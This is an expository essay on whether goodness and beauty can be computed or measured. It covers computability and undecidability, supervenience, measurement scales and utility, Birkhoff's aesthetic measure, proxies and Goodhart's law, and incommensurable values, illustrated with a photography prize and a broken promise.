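# Can Value Be Computed? Measurement, Open-Ended Concepts and the Limits of Prediction

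## What it would mean to compute a value

In ethics and aesthetics, to claim that value cannot be computed is to claim that no mechanical procedure can settle what is good, right or beautiful. "Not computable" has had an exact meaning since the 1930s, when logicians worked out what a mechanical procedure is and proved that, for some precisely defined mathematical questions, no such procedure can answer every instance. Philosophers who say that goodness is not computable may intend that meaning, but some mean that goodness is hard to measure, and others that nothing has yet settled how the word "good" will be used in the future. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

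One imaginary program awards a photography society's annual prize. It receives every photograph entered and picks the winner on beauty alone. A second program receives a description of a promise and of the circumstances in which someone proposes to break it, and outputs "right" or "not right". For example, Ann has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but her father falls ill on Friday night. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, calls the second program's kind of task an "algorithmic moral question": given an action x, determine whether x has moral property P. Here x is Ann's breaking her promise and P is rightness.

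A program can print a verdict on Ann, just as a coin toss can produce one. People disagree about whether a program could print the correct verdict every time, and whether a correct verdict always exists.

### Functions, sets and lists

In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input. A function is computable if a fixed, finite program can produce its output for every input in a finite number of steps. Addition is computable, and so is a postal tariff, which assigns a price to each combination of weight and destination. The program is fixed, so nobody may change it when a hard case arrives, and finite, so it can't contain infinitely many special cases.

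For yes-or-no questions, computability usually means decidability. A set is decidable if some program can correctly determine, for every item, whether it belongs to the set. The dates that fall on a Sunday form a decidable set, and so do the prime numbers, since a program can test a number by trying every smaller number above 1 as a divisor.

A set is listable, or "recursively enumerable" to logicians, if some program can print its members one after another, even if it never identifies what lies outside the set. The list is like the guest book at a party that never ends. Everyone who comes is in the book sooner or later, but a missing name never proves that the person is not coming. The polynomial equations that have a solution in whole numbers form a listable set, because a program can try ever larger values in ever more equations and print each equation it solves. An equation it has not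 printed may still have a solution, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no program can determine for every equation whether it has one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains, a set is decidable exactly when one program can list its members and another can list everything outside it. To find out whether an item belongs to the set, one runs both programs side by side and waits for the item to appear on one of the lists.

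For almost all sets of whole numbers, no program can decide which numbers belong, even though each set is definite. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, but no such numbering can cover every set of whole numbers. This matters less for ethics than it might seem to, because any concept that people can define in words also has a finite definition, and one can number the definitions too. The counting argument therefore doesn't settle whether a program could decide what is "beautiful".

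Alan Turing considered the programs that eventually halt when run on their own text. Suppose a program D could always tell whether a given program does so. One could then build a program C that takes any program's text, runs D on it, loops forever if D outputs "halts", and stops if D outputs "does not halt". When run on its own text, C halts exactly when D outputs "does not halt". So D is wrong about C, and no such D exists. The set of programs that halt on their own text can still be listed by running every program on its own text, in rotation, and printing the number of each one that stops. The set is also precisely defined, because every program either halts on its own text or does not.

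The extension of a concept is everything the concept correctly applies to. The extension of "bicycle" is all bicycles, and that of "even number" is 0, 2, 4 and so on. To ask whether a program can compute a concept is to ask whether the concept's extension is a decidable set, which assumes that it has a definite one. People use normative concepts to say what is good, right, beautiful or called for, and not merely what is the case. Calling the slices of a cake unequal is descriptive, while calling the division unfair is normative. Similarly, saying that a proof in arithmetic has forty lines describes it, while calling it elegant praises it. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, gives the example of promises. An act may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" does not just mean "keeps a promise", and sometimes keeping one is not right.

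### Three claims and a test

With these terms in hand, "value is not computable" comes apart into three claims.

- (a) The measurement claim: a photograph's beauty, or the rightness of Ann's choice, is a definite matter, but people lack the means to find it out reliably.
- (b) The undecidability claim: the extension of "beautiful" or "right" is definite, so that every case has a correct verdict, but no single program gives the correct verdict in every case.
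- (c) The open-endedness claim: the extension is not fixed. For some cases nothing yet makes either verdict correct, so there is no function for a program to compute or fail to compute.

A concept cannot be both undecidable and open-ended over the same range of cases, because a set has to be definite before anyone can prove that no program decides it. Turing's theorem concerns definite sets, so it does not support the claim that "good" is open-ended.

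We can tell the claims apart by asking whether a complete description of the case, perfect instruments and unlimited computing time would settle the verdict. If they would, the obstacle was measurement or resources. If they would not, the claim is undecidability when there is a correct verdict that the program misses, and open-endedness when there is no correct verdict.

The description used in the test must avoid normative words, or one could pass by writing "and the photograph is beautiful" into the file. "Unlimited" time means any finite number of steps, however large. The same program must also handle every case, because if Ann's case has a correct answer, one of two very short programs, "print right" and "print not right", will give it. A stronger idealisation helps to distinguish undecidability from open-endedness. A being that could survey an endless computation at a glance would see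 whether a program ever halts, but that power would not help with a concept whose extension nothing has fixed.

Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, comes close to an extreme version of the measurement claim. He argues that no finite set of tests or metrics can measure how good anyone or anything is at judging art or morality, because whoever does the measuring is too entangled with the thing measured. He compares this to trying to look at both of your own shoulders at once, though somebody else can see both. In the same way, Prewitt writes, there may be a "truth of the matter from some vantage point other than our own". By the test, then, his argument is about measuring instruments. It gives no reason to think that "beautiful" lacks an extension, and it does not bear on whether a program given readings from that other vantage point could decide the question.

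*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) contains the cleanest model of the undecidability claim. A villain who claims to have repented has written the control software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot must hold her in custody if any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and must release her otherwise. There is one right action, nothing is hidden, and every step is deterministic. Yet no algorithm can find the right action for every program she might have written, because one that did would also solve the halting problem. Englert and colleagues add that this holds however long the robot is allowed to take, provided that it finishes.

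The example proves that the undecidability claim is coherent for at least one moral question, but it proves little about value as such. The moral rule in the story, to let her go if the switch is safe, is simple. The only difficulty is determining what a piece of software will do, which is not a moral question. An argument that rightness itself is undecidable would have to locate the difficulty in the step from the facts to the verdict.

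To illustrate open-endedness, suppose someone enters a photograph of a kind no judge has ever seen, and neither the facts about the picture nor past use of "beautiful" makes one verdict correct. Judges who gave it the prize would be extending the concept, and a program that gave it the prize would be neither right nor wrong. Whether such cases exist is a question for aesthetics, not for the theory of computation.

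### Why a finite list is always computable

Suppose that this year's competition has 4,000 entries, and that each of them definitely is or is not beautiful. Then there is a program that classifies them all correctly by looking up each photograph in a table of verdicts. This program exists even if nobody knows the verdicts, because there are 2 to the power of 4,000 ways to fill in the table, each of them is a program, and one of them is correct. The same holds for any finite list of cases with fixed verdicts. Passamonti illustrates a decidable problem with the prime numbers between 1 and 1,000, which a table of 168 entries would settle.

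The undecidability claim therefore needs an infinite domain, and the prize has no obvious one. A digital image of a thousand by a thousand pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, is one of 2 to the power of 24,000,000 possible images, a number with more than seven million digits but still finite. If beauty depended on the pixels alone and every image had a definite verdict, the beauty of all images of that size would be trivially computable. People have also made only finitely many promises so far, so the claim has to cover every possible promise, in circumstances whose descriptions can be any length. Englert and colleagues get their infinite domain in the same way, from the infinitely many programs that the engineer might have written.

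It is reasonable to object that a giant table is a trick, because people want a program that judges beauty to be much shorter than the list of its verdicts, and they want to be able to write it without knowing the verdicts beforehand. But this is a demand for a compact and usable rule, and whether moral knowledge fits into such rules is a different question from whether it is computable. The table also doesn't solve the problem of open-endedness. Where no verdict is correct, a clerk can still write something in the row, but the entry records the clerk's decision rather than a fact.

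### What supervenience gives and what it does not

A common argument that value can be computed starts from supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value without differing in some other respect. Most moral philosophers accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the general form as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". The Encyclopedia's *Supervenience in Ethics* uses the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that no other act could be exactly like this one, with the same sum, method, trust from the client and consequences, and yet be right. In arithmetic, whether a whole number is even supervenes on its last decimal digit, because two numbers with the same last digit are either both even or both odd. The converse fails, since 2 and 4 have different last digits but are both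 even.

If Ann's case and another agree in every relevant respect, then, they get the same verdict. This makes the verdict a function of the relevant facts, but it doesn't follow that a program could compute it. A function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, and supervenience provides no method for getting from one to the other. For example, whether a program halts on a given input supervenes on the text of the program and the input, because identical programs behave identically on identical inputs. There is therefore a function that pairs each program and input with the correct answer, but no program can compute it.

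Supervenience may not yield even that much. A program takes in a finite string of symbols, whereas the principle concerns properties, and philosophers disagree about which properties value depends on. Including all properties makes the principle trivial. Frank Jackson proposed the properties that descriptive words pick out, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ethics records the objection that a language like ours may be too poor to express every difference that matters morally. The prize raises the same difficulty. A perfect forgery of a painting has the same arrangement of colours as the original, but the Encyclopedia calls it "more controversial" whether the forgery is just as beautiful. If beauty depends partly on how someone came to make the picture, an image file is not a complete description, and the count of possible images above does not settle the matter.

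Supervenience is also compatible with open-ended concepts. On one version, which concerns only judgments, it is a mistake to treat two cases as morally different while believing them identical in every other respect. A person can accept this and still deny that there are any moral facts. If nothing has yet settled whether a strange new photograph is beautiful, nothing has settled it for an exact duplicate either, and the judges can satisfy supervenience by giving the prize to both or to neither. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports wide agreement among philosophers that supervenience does not fully capture the idea of one thing determining another. Supervenience is the claim that two sets of properties vary together, and it does not explain why they do.

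### No program, no fast program, no known program

People also say "it can't be computed" when a program exists but would take too long. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the difference with a salad bar. Ingredients that are delicious separately may be disgusting together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, and a diner who can imagine the exact taste of one salad per second would need about 34 years to consider them all. At a billion salads per second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 36 years. (The paper mistakenly gives the last figure as "37 billion years".) The example assumes that the diner judges every taste perfectly, and the search always finds the best salad eventually, so the only obstacle is time.

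Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The salad problem is intractable by that standard, because each new ingredient doubles the work. An undecidable problem is one that no program can solve, however fast it runs. Mundici and Sieg (1998), in *Computability theory*, note that the definition of a computable function sets no limit on time or space, and that feasibility is a separate concept.

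Writers on ethics sometimes confuse intractability with undecidability. Passamonti concludes that moral reasoning is "computationally intractable" because of the halting problem, but the proof that the halting problem is undecidable does not depend on speed. Stenseke distinguishes the two concepts but uses both to conclude that perfect moral machines are impossible. Only undecidability rules out such a machine, since intractability allows one that is perfect but very slow. The same question can be intractable for one kind of system and undecidable for another. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal on checking whether an AI system has a given alignment property (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) on every possible input. For feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody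 knows a method that is fast in all cases. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable.

Lastly, a fast program may exist without anyone knowing which program it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computability describes a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could say whether it would halt. One of two one-line programs, "print yes" and "print no", gave the correct answer all along, and Andrew Wiles's proof showed that it was "print no".

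Ethics may be in the position of mathematics before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, when a correct program existed but nobody knew which one it was. Suppose that one program could work out which of Ann's options produces more happiness, and another could work out whether everyone could act on her principle. If rightness depends on just one of these things, then it is computable, and philosophers who disagree about which one it is disagree about which program to run. Supervenience doesn't settle their disagreement, because it implies only that some property or other goes with rightness, and "we may not know which", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ethics puts it. Perfect instruments wouldn't settle it either, unless one of them could detect the true moral theory. We would expect thoughtful people to disagree about promises or photographs if they didn't know the right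 program, but also if the concept had no fixed extension. Their disagreement doesn't support the claim that rightness or beauty is undecidable, which requires a proof about every possible program.

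## Measuring value: scales, instruments and error

According to the measurement claim, beauty and goodness are definite quantities that we don't yet have good instruments to measure, as temperature was before the thermometer. Two judges may disagree about a photograph because both are poor instruments for measuring its beauty. Similarly, a person who enters a room from the snow and another who enters from a sauna will disagree about whether the room is warm, even though it has a definite temperature.

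Anyone can assign numbers to photographs, as a thermometer assigns them to rooms, but the numbers measure something only if certain comparisons between the photographs hold.

### From comparisons to numbers

In the representational theory of measurement, measuring means assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. Suppose the photography society wants a better photograph always to have a higher number, and equally good ones to have the same number. This is possible only if, of any two photographs, at least one is at least as good as the other (completeness). It also requires that whenever A equals or beats B, and B equals or beats C, A equals or beats C too (transitivity).

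For a finite set of entries, these conditions are enough to represent the ranking with numbers. We can score each photograph by counting the entries it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is better than B, then A is at least as good as every entry that B is at least as good as. A's count also includes A itself, which B's count does not, so A's score is higher. If neither of two photographs is better and they are not equal, completeness fails, and giving each photograph a single number cannot represent the ranking.

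The result is an ordinal scale, on which only the order of the numbers carries information. Any relabelling that keeps the order is just as good. Suppose one judge gives photograph A a 1 and photograph B a 3, and another gives A a 5 and B a 2. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. If the grades 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are relabelled 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, their order stays the same, but A's grades become 1 and 7, with a mean of 4, and B's become 5 and 4, with a mean of 4.5. B now has the higher mean, although the first judge still ranks B higher and the second still ranks A higher. Anyone who averages star ratings assumes that the step from one star to two is as large as the step from four to five.

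Even when the steps on a scale are equal, averaging discards information. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* that judges who nearly agree can produce the same mean score as judges who are sharply divided.

An interval scale preserves comparisons between differences as well as order. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales that differ only in their zero point and unit. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. Comparisons of means also stay the same when we convert between the scales. But "twice as warm" does not carry over, because 20 is twice 10, while the Fahrenheit equivalents are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

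"Twice as long" makes sense because length has a ratio scale, on which only the unit is a matter of choice. That scale is based on a physical operation, laying rods end to end, which must obey certain rules. For example, if one rod is longer than another, it must still be longer after equal rods are added to both, and enough copies of a short rod must exceed the length of any long one (the Archimedean axiom). A judge who calls one photograph twice as beautiful as another is therefore claiming much more than a preference, because her statement assumes that beauty also has a ratio scale.

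### A scale built from gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get an interval scale from choices alone, without asking anyone to compare the sizes of two differences. Suppose Clara may win one of several prints. Her favourite gets the number 1 and her least favourite gets 0. To place any other print, such as a harbour scene, we offer her a choice between that print for certain and a gamble that yields her favourite with probability p and her least favourite otherwise. When p is close to 1 she takes the gamble, and when it is close to 0 she takes the harbour scene. At some value in between, say 0.7, she doesn't mind which she gets, and that value is the harbour scene's utility.

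The method works if Clara's preferences among gambles are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Continuity requires, roughly, that a switching point such as 0.7 always exists. Independence requires that if she prefers one print to another, she also prefers a gamble offering the first to an otherwise identical gamble offering the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that she then always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Her preferences determine these utilities once a zero and a unit are chosen. If a portrait has utility 0.4, she must be indifferent between the harbour and an even chance of the favourite or the portrait, because half of 1 plus half of 0.4 is 0.7.

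Real people often violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais described a case in 1953. Many people would rather have one million for certain than an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet the same people would rather have a 10 per cent chance of five million than an 11 per cent chance of one million. Removing an 89 per cent chance of one million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence rules out this pattern of choices. No von Neumann-Morgenstern scale exists for someone who chooses this way.

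If someone satisfies the conditions, the scale describes her choices, but treating it as a scale of value requires a further argument. Clara's figure for the harbour may be 0.7 because the harbour is nearly as good as her favourite, or because she dislikes gambling and favours the print she is certain to get.

The scale also doesn't compare one person with another. Suppose Ben's utilities are 0.2 for the harbour and 0.6 for the portrait, Clara's are 0.7 and 0.4, and the society wants to hang the print with the greater total. The portrait wins by 1.0 to 0.9. But Clara's unit was arbitrary, so we can multiply all her utilities by ten and still describe her choices correctly. The harbour then wins by 7.2 to 4.6. We could require everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1, but we would then be deciding that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everybody, which no choice among gambles can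 show.

### Values as magnitudes

A realist about value can reply that Clara's choices are at most evidence of value, as the height of a column of mercury is evidence of temperature. *Taking values seriously* (Bykvist 2021) gives the strongest version of this reply. On this account, values are magnitudes like lengths and masses, abstract entities that can exist even if nothing has them. The length 3.7 million kilometres, for example, exists even if no object is exactly that long. One photograph is better than another if its value is greater, and numbers are only labels for these magnitudes.

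This makes sense of comparisons that a ranking of objects cannot express. If Ben could have been a better man than he is, then some value he could have had is greater than the value he has, but it doesn't follow that he could have been better than himself. Bykvist treats claims about the past and about mistaken beliefs in the same way.

Bykvist applies the axioms to magnitudes of value instead of the objects that have them, which helps most with ratio scales. People, paintings and birthday parties can't be combined by laying them end to end like rods, and the world may not contain enough equally good copies of them to satisfy the Archimedean axiom. Copying can even destroy the value being measured, since a rare stamp loses value as copies of it appear. Magnitudes avoid these difficulties. One metre combined with one metre is two metres, however many rods there are. Likewise, a positive value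 combined with itself is a greater value, and x is twice as good as y if x's value is y's value combined with itself. The neutral value, like zero in addition, makes no difference when combined with any other value. Good things have more than the neutral value and bad things have less.

He can also accept what G. E. Moore called organic unities, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Suppose that looking at either of two very similar paintings is worth 5, and so is listening to a certain piece of music. Seeing one painting and then hearing the music may be better than seeing both paintings, because it offers more variety. The rule that swapping equals for equals leaves a total unchanged then fails if it is applied to experiences. But if the varied pair has an extra value of 2 as a pair, the totals are 12 and 10, and the values themselves add up in the ordinary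 way.

The theory requires many abstract entities, with a separate family for each kind of value that does not reduce to another. Bykvist thinks the gain in explanation justifies them, as it does for sets in mathematics. A more serious limitation is that the theory supplies no instrument for measuring value. He suggests choosing a standard, such as one particular pleasure, and looking for things exactly as good. But to do this we must already know which things are equally good, which he admits is a problem for every realist. It is also unclear which way of combining objects corresponds to adding their values. Rods of 3 and 4 metres span 7 metres when laid in a line but only 5 when joined at a right angle, and Bykvist grants that it is hard to say what makes the first arrangement the correct one.

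He also leaves open whether all values of a kind are comparable, and which kinds satisfy the Archimedean axiom. His account therefore shows that the measurement claim is coherent and specifies what an instrument would have to detect. It is less useful against someone who doubts that questions about what is better always have definite answers, because the main evidence for it is how neatly it explains comparisons they may not accept.

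### Two attempts at a formula

The American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed an instrument in *Aesthetic Measure* (1933). He defined an object's aesthetic measure as M = O/C, its order divided by its complexity. Complexity stands for the effort of attention needed to perceive the object, and order for the harmony and symmetry that make the effort rewarding. He wrote separate scoring rules for polygons, vases, melodies and verse, and meant the scores to compare objects only within a class. *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (Douchová, 2015) sets out his rules for polygons. Here they are, slightly simplified, for an upright square and for a regular six-pointed star standing on one point.

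| Quantity | Scoring rule | Square | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, vertical symmetry | 1 if the left half mirrors the right | 1 | 1 |
| E, balance | 1 if the figure looks well balanced, otherwise 0 or −1 | 1 | 1 |
| R, rotation | half the number of turns that bring the figure back to its first position, up to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| HV, fit to a grid | 2 if all sides are horizontal or vertical, 1 for some slanted grids | 2 | 1 |
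| F, unsatisfactory form | subtract 1 or 2 for faults such as very narrow angles | 0 | 0 |
| O, order | V + E + R + HV − F | 6 | 6 |
| C, complexity | number of straight lines on which the sides lie | 4 | 6 |
| M | O/C | 1.5 | 1 |

The star has twelve sides, but they lie on only six lines. Tipping the square onto a corner lowers its fit to the grid from 2 to 1 and its score to 1.25.

No polygon scores higher on Birkhoff's measure than the upright square. Order cannot exceed 7, so a figure with five or more lines scores at most 1.4. No triangle scores more than 7/6, and the square scores highest among figures with four lines. Birkhoff noticed this "theorem" himself and warned that such reasoning "becomes a mere game if carried too far".

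The square and the star have the same order, so the square scores higher only because Birkhoff divides order by complexity. The French information theorist Abraham Moles later multiplied the two instead, which gives the star 36 and the square 24. The evidence on taste supports Moles on this point. According to *Comparison of Outlier-Tolerant Models for Measuring Visual Complexity*, Hans Eysenck's comparisons of Birkhoff's formula with people's ratings suggested that order and complexity both add to beauty. *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape* (2015) reports experiments in which people found polygons more attractive when they had longer outlines or more indentations.

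Psychologists began testing the formula on volunteers soon after the book came out, and Douchová reports that none of their results confirmed it. She also records the objection that the tests asked what people prefer, not how they judge the object. The objection has some force, because Birkhoff deliberately excluded personal and cultural associations. But if nobody's liking counts as evidence, it is hard to say why M measures beauty rather than just symmetry per line.

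*On the beauty of vases* (Hübner and Ufken, 2023) tested Birkhoff's rules for scoring vases against people's ratings. Sixty people, mostly students, used a sliding scale to rate how much they liked each of 25 outlines drawn for the study, which varied in width and curvature. Birkhoff's rules count ratios of exactly 1:1 or 1:2 between certain distances, and they gave the 25 vases only two different scores. The correlation between those scores and the average ratings was 0.20, which could easily be chance. A modified version that gives partial credit for ratios close to 1:1 or 1:2 reached 0.48.

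By contrast, a statistical model using only width and curvature accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. Hübner and Ufken fitted the model to those same 25 averages, so the figure does not show how well it would predict ratings of new vases. Still, the result suggests that Birkhoff failed partly because of his particular formula, and that average liking for simple shapes can follow a fairly simple rule.

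However, an average rating may not match any individual's taste. *Social groups and polarization of aesthetic values from symmetry and complexity* mapped each participant's ratings separately and found that the maps differed widely. Birkhoff's measure implies that people should dislike images with little symmetry the most, but some participants did not.

The philosopher Robert S. Hartman wanted a "science of value" covering everything from geometrical figures to persons. He based it on the principle that a thing is good if it has all the properties in its concept. Each property counts equally, so if the concept of a chair contains five properties, a chair with four of them has four fifths of the value of a good chair.

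Hartman then distinguished three kinds of value by the number of properties involved. Systemic value belongs to mental constructs such as the geometrical circle, whose definitions contain finitely many properties. Extrinsic value belongs to things as members of a class, such as chairs, and he assigned it the size of the set of whole numbers, the smallest infinity. Intrinsic value belongs to unique individuals, especially persons. He thought a full description of a person would need as many properties as there are points on a line, which Georg Cantor had proved in the nineteenth century to be a larger infinity. Hartman hoped to derive the superior worth of persons from this mathematics.

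Part of the derivation relies on a supposed theorem that any collection of material objects is at most as large as the set of whole numbers. Critics say that mathematics contains no such theorem. They also object to the derivation's use of fractions with an infinite number in the denominator, which have no role in the ordinary arithmetic of infinite sets.

That arithmetic fits value poorly. Removing one property from an infinite set leaves just as many, so a chair with a missing leg would score the same as a sound one. Combining two infinite sets of the same size gives a set no larger than either, so saving two people would be worth no more than saving one. The finite part of the scheme is also flawed, because it counts a chair's missing seat as no greater a loss than a missing back. And a thumbscrew would count as excellent if it had everything its concept requires, even though it is an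 instrument of torture.

### When a proxy picks the winner

If nobody can measure value directly, the natural alternative is a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to rise and fall with value. A proxy can be accurate on average and still fail among the items people use it to select.

A hypothetical set of 33 photographs contains three with a true value of 6 and thirty with a true value of 5. A photography society's panel scores them. At each level, it scores a third of the photographs 2 points too low, a third correctly and a third 2 points too high, so the average score is correct. The society then shortlists the eleven photographs that scored 7 or more. The panel overrated all of them; one has a true value of 6 and ten have a true value of 5. Their average score is about 7.1, but their average true value is about 5.1, the same as for the whole set. The shortlist is therefore no better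 on average than a random draw, because the society selected for the panel's errors.

More panels would help here, because random errors tend to cancel out, but they would not correct a systematic error. Suppose the society scores 100 photographs by how many visitors stop in front of them. For 99 of them the score equals the true value, with 33 each at 2, 4 and 6. The last has a true value of 1 but scores 10 because it hangs beside the coffee table. The correlation between score and value across all 100 is 0.86, far better than anything Birkhoff's formula achieved with vases. Yet the worst photograph in the room has the highest score, and it would still have the highest score if visitors were counted for another week.

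The problem gets worse once the entrants understand the rule. Next year thirty of them will ask for the wall by the coffee, and the correlation that made the proxy useful will no longer hold. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The argument gives a reason to distrust high scores, but it assumes that each photograph has a true value, so it gives no reason to doubt that such a value exists.

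### Bad instruments or a bad idea

Naukkarinen (2010), in *Why Beauty Still Cannot Be Measured*, starts with his own back yard. He can see that it looks good. A surveyor can find its area from a map without visiting it, but if a friend doesn't think the yard is beautiful, Naukkarinen can't use a map or scale to show that it is. He gives many reasons for this, some specific to the instruments tried so far and others that would apply to any instrument.

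Naukkarinen's criticisms of research on universal taste mostly concern its instruments. Some writers argue that people everywhere evolved to like landscapes that resemble the savanna, with open views, water and places to hide. He looked up the studies behind this claim and found that many used a limited set of photographs and a five-point scale, sometimes with only tens of participants. Better studies could correct all of these faults. Brain scans have a different fault, because good music activates the same pleasure areas as sex or a good meal. A scanner that reads those areas therefore measures pleasure in general, which is at best a proxy for beauty.

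He also contrasts measuring with judging, because a new judge can reverse a verdict while a new surveyor does not change the area of the yard. But verdicts on warmth also depended on the judge when people judged it by hand. He is right that beauty has no evenly divided scale, but an ordinal scale does not need equal steps. Geologists rank minerals by which scratches which, and the steps between those ranks are far from equal.

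In Naukkarinen's example of the weeds, a yard that looks lovely may turn gloomy when one learns that somebody used extremely poisonous chemicals on it, though its area stays the same. If the gloom is a change in the yard's beauty, then beauty depends on more than the visible surface, as it may with a perfect forgery. An instrument that measured only the surface would then lack some of the input it needs. This is still a problem about instruments, but a hard one, because he holds that anything about the object may turn out to matter and that nobody can know in advance what will.

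A more sensitive device will not help if nothing settles which property is being judged. When someone calls a yard "awesome", for example, it is often unclear whether the judgment is aesthetic at all. Naukkarinen also requires every aesthetic judge to have seen, heard or felt the object personally. Under this requirement, a reading on a dial would not be an aesthetic judgment, but it could still be correct, just as a person who has never tasted a soup can know from a reliable friend that it is too salty.

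Naukkarinen's most radical claim is that beauty is a matter for discussion, in which "the point is to get others to agree, not to find an absolute truth". If he is right, there is no quantity for an instrument to measure. He argues this partly because in everyday life people have no method except talking. But people once had no other method for temperature either, so the lack of one doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. Naukkarinen also finds it difficult to say whether aesthetic and scientific judgments differ absolutely or only in degree. His better argument uses the philosopher Frank Sibley's thesis that no set of non-aesthetic features can guarantee that an aesthetic term applies. That thesis is about aesthetic concepts themselves, so it would hold even if we could measure line, colour and proportion perfectly.

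## When neither option is better and they are not equal

Even an ordinal scale requires a complete ranking, in which one of any two items ranks higher or the two tie. But a judge who compares a flawless portrait with a clumsy, startling street scene may think that neither is better and that they are not equal. If she is right, the ranking is incomplete, and a more sensitive instrument would not complete it.

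In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) distinguished two kinds of incompleteness in a ranking. Incompleteness is tentative if nobody has ranked a pair yet but someone might with more thought or information. It is assertive if someone claims that the pair has no ranking. If the photography society's jury never got round to comparing the portrait with the street scene, the incompleteness is tentative and the jury has a measurement problem. If the jurors spend a week on the two pictures and conclude that neither is better and that they are not equal, the incompleteness is assertive, because they are making a claim about the pictures. Sen also pointed out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. The society must award its prize on Friday, so a photograph can win without anyone having ranked it above the others.

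### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for assertive incompleteness starts with two good options of very different kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) calls the argument the "Small-Improvement Argument". Applied to Raz's example, it runs as follows.

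1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore the original two careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. If two parcels weigh the same, sticking a stamp on one makes it heavier than the other. Likewise, if two careers were equally good, a small rise in salary for one should make it better than the other, but it seems not to.

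One objection is that one career may be better and we fail to see it. Someone comparing two parcels by hand may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after adding a stamp to one. Yet the parcels have exact weights, and one may have been heavier all along. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You have tasted both drinks, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing.

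Chang admits that a sceptic could accept this for drinks and deny it for careers, where nobody has such authority. She therefore imagines a committee comparing two philosophers' published work. After reading everything and consulting widely, its members conclude that neither philosopher has shown more talent. They think they have positive evidence that neither is ahead, whereas the person with the parcels only reports being unable to tell. The sceptic has to explain why careful people so regularly reach this kind of conclusion if it is mistaken. That is some reason to doubt the sceptic, but it doesn't prove that the committee is right.

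She also gives a version that does not depend on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. Adding enough dollars to a legal career makes it better than the musical one, and removing enough makes it worse. Suppose that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then there is a legal salary in between at which neither career is better. The two can't be equal at that salary, because if they were, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. A sceptic will answer that some particular dollar does turn the legal career from worse to better, though nobody could find out which.

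### A range of weights

A small numerical model illustrates this disagreement. Suppose the society scores photographs for craft and originality. Photograph A gets 8 for craft and 5 for originality, B gets 5 and 8, and A+, a slightly better print of A, gets 8.5 and 5. The society accepts any weight on craft from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remaining weight on originality. It counts one photograph as better than another only if its weighted total is higher at every accepted weight.

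| Photograph | Total with craft at 0.4 | Total with craft at 0.5 | Total with craft at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 5) | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| A+ (8.5, 5) | 6.4 | 6.75 | 7.1 |
| B (5, 8) | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

A, A+ and B follow the pattern of the small-improvement argument. A+ scores higher than A at every weight. B scores higher than both when craft counts for 0.4 and lower than both when it counts for 0.6, so B is neither better nor worse than either of them. A and B tie at 0.5, but they are not equal overall, because their totals differ at every other weight.

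The model also shows when Chang's principle about the dollar holds. If 0.5 were the only correct weight, a photograph scoring 5 for originality would lose to B if it scored 7.9 for craft and beat B if it scored 8.1, so a small change in craft would take it from worse than B to better. With the whole range of weights, the same photograph loses to B only if its craft score is below 7 and wins only if it is above 9.5, so no small change can do this. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore already doubts the sceptic's belief that one exact weighting is correct.

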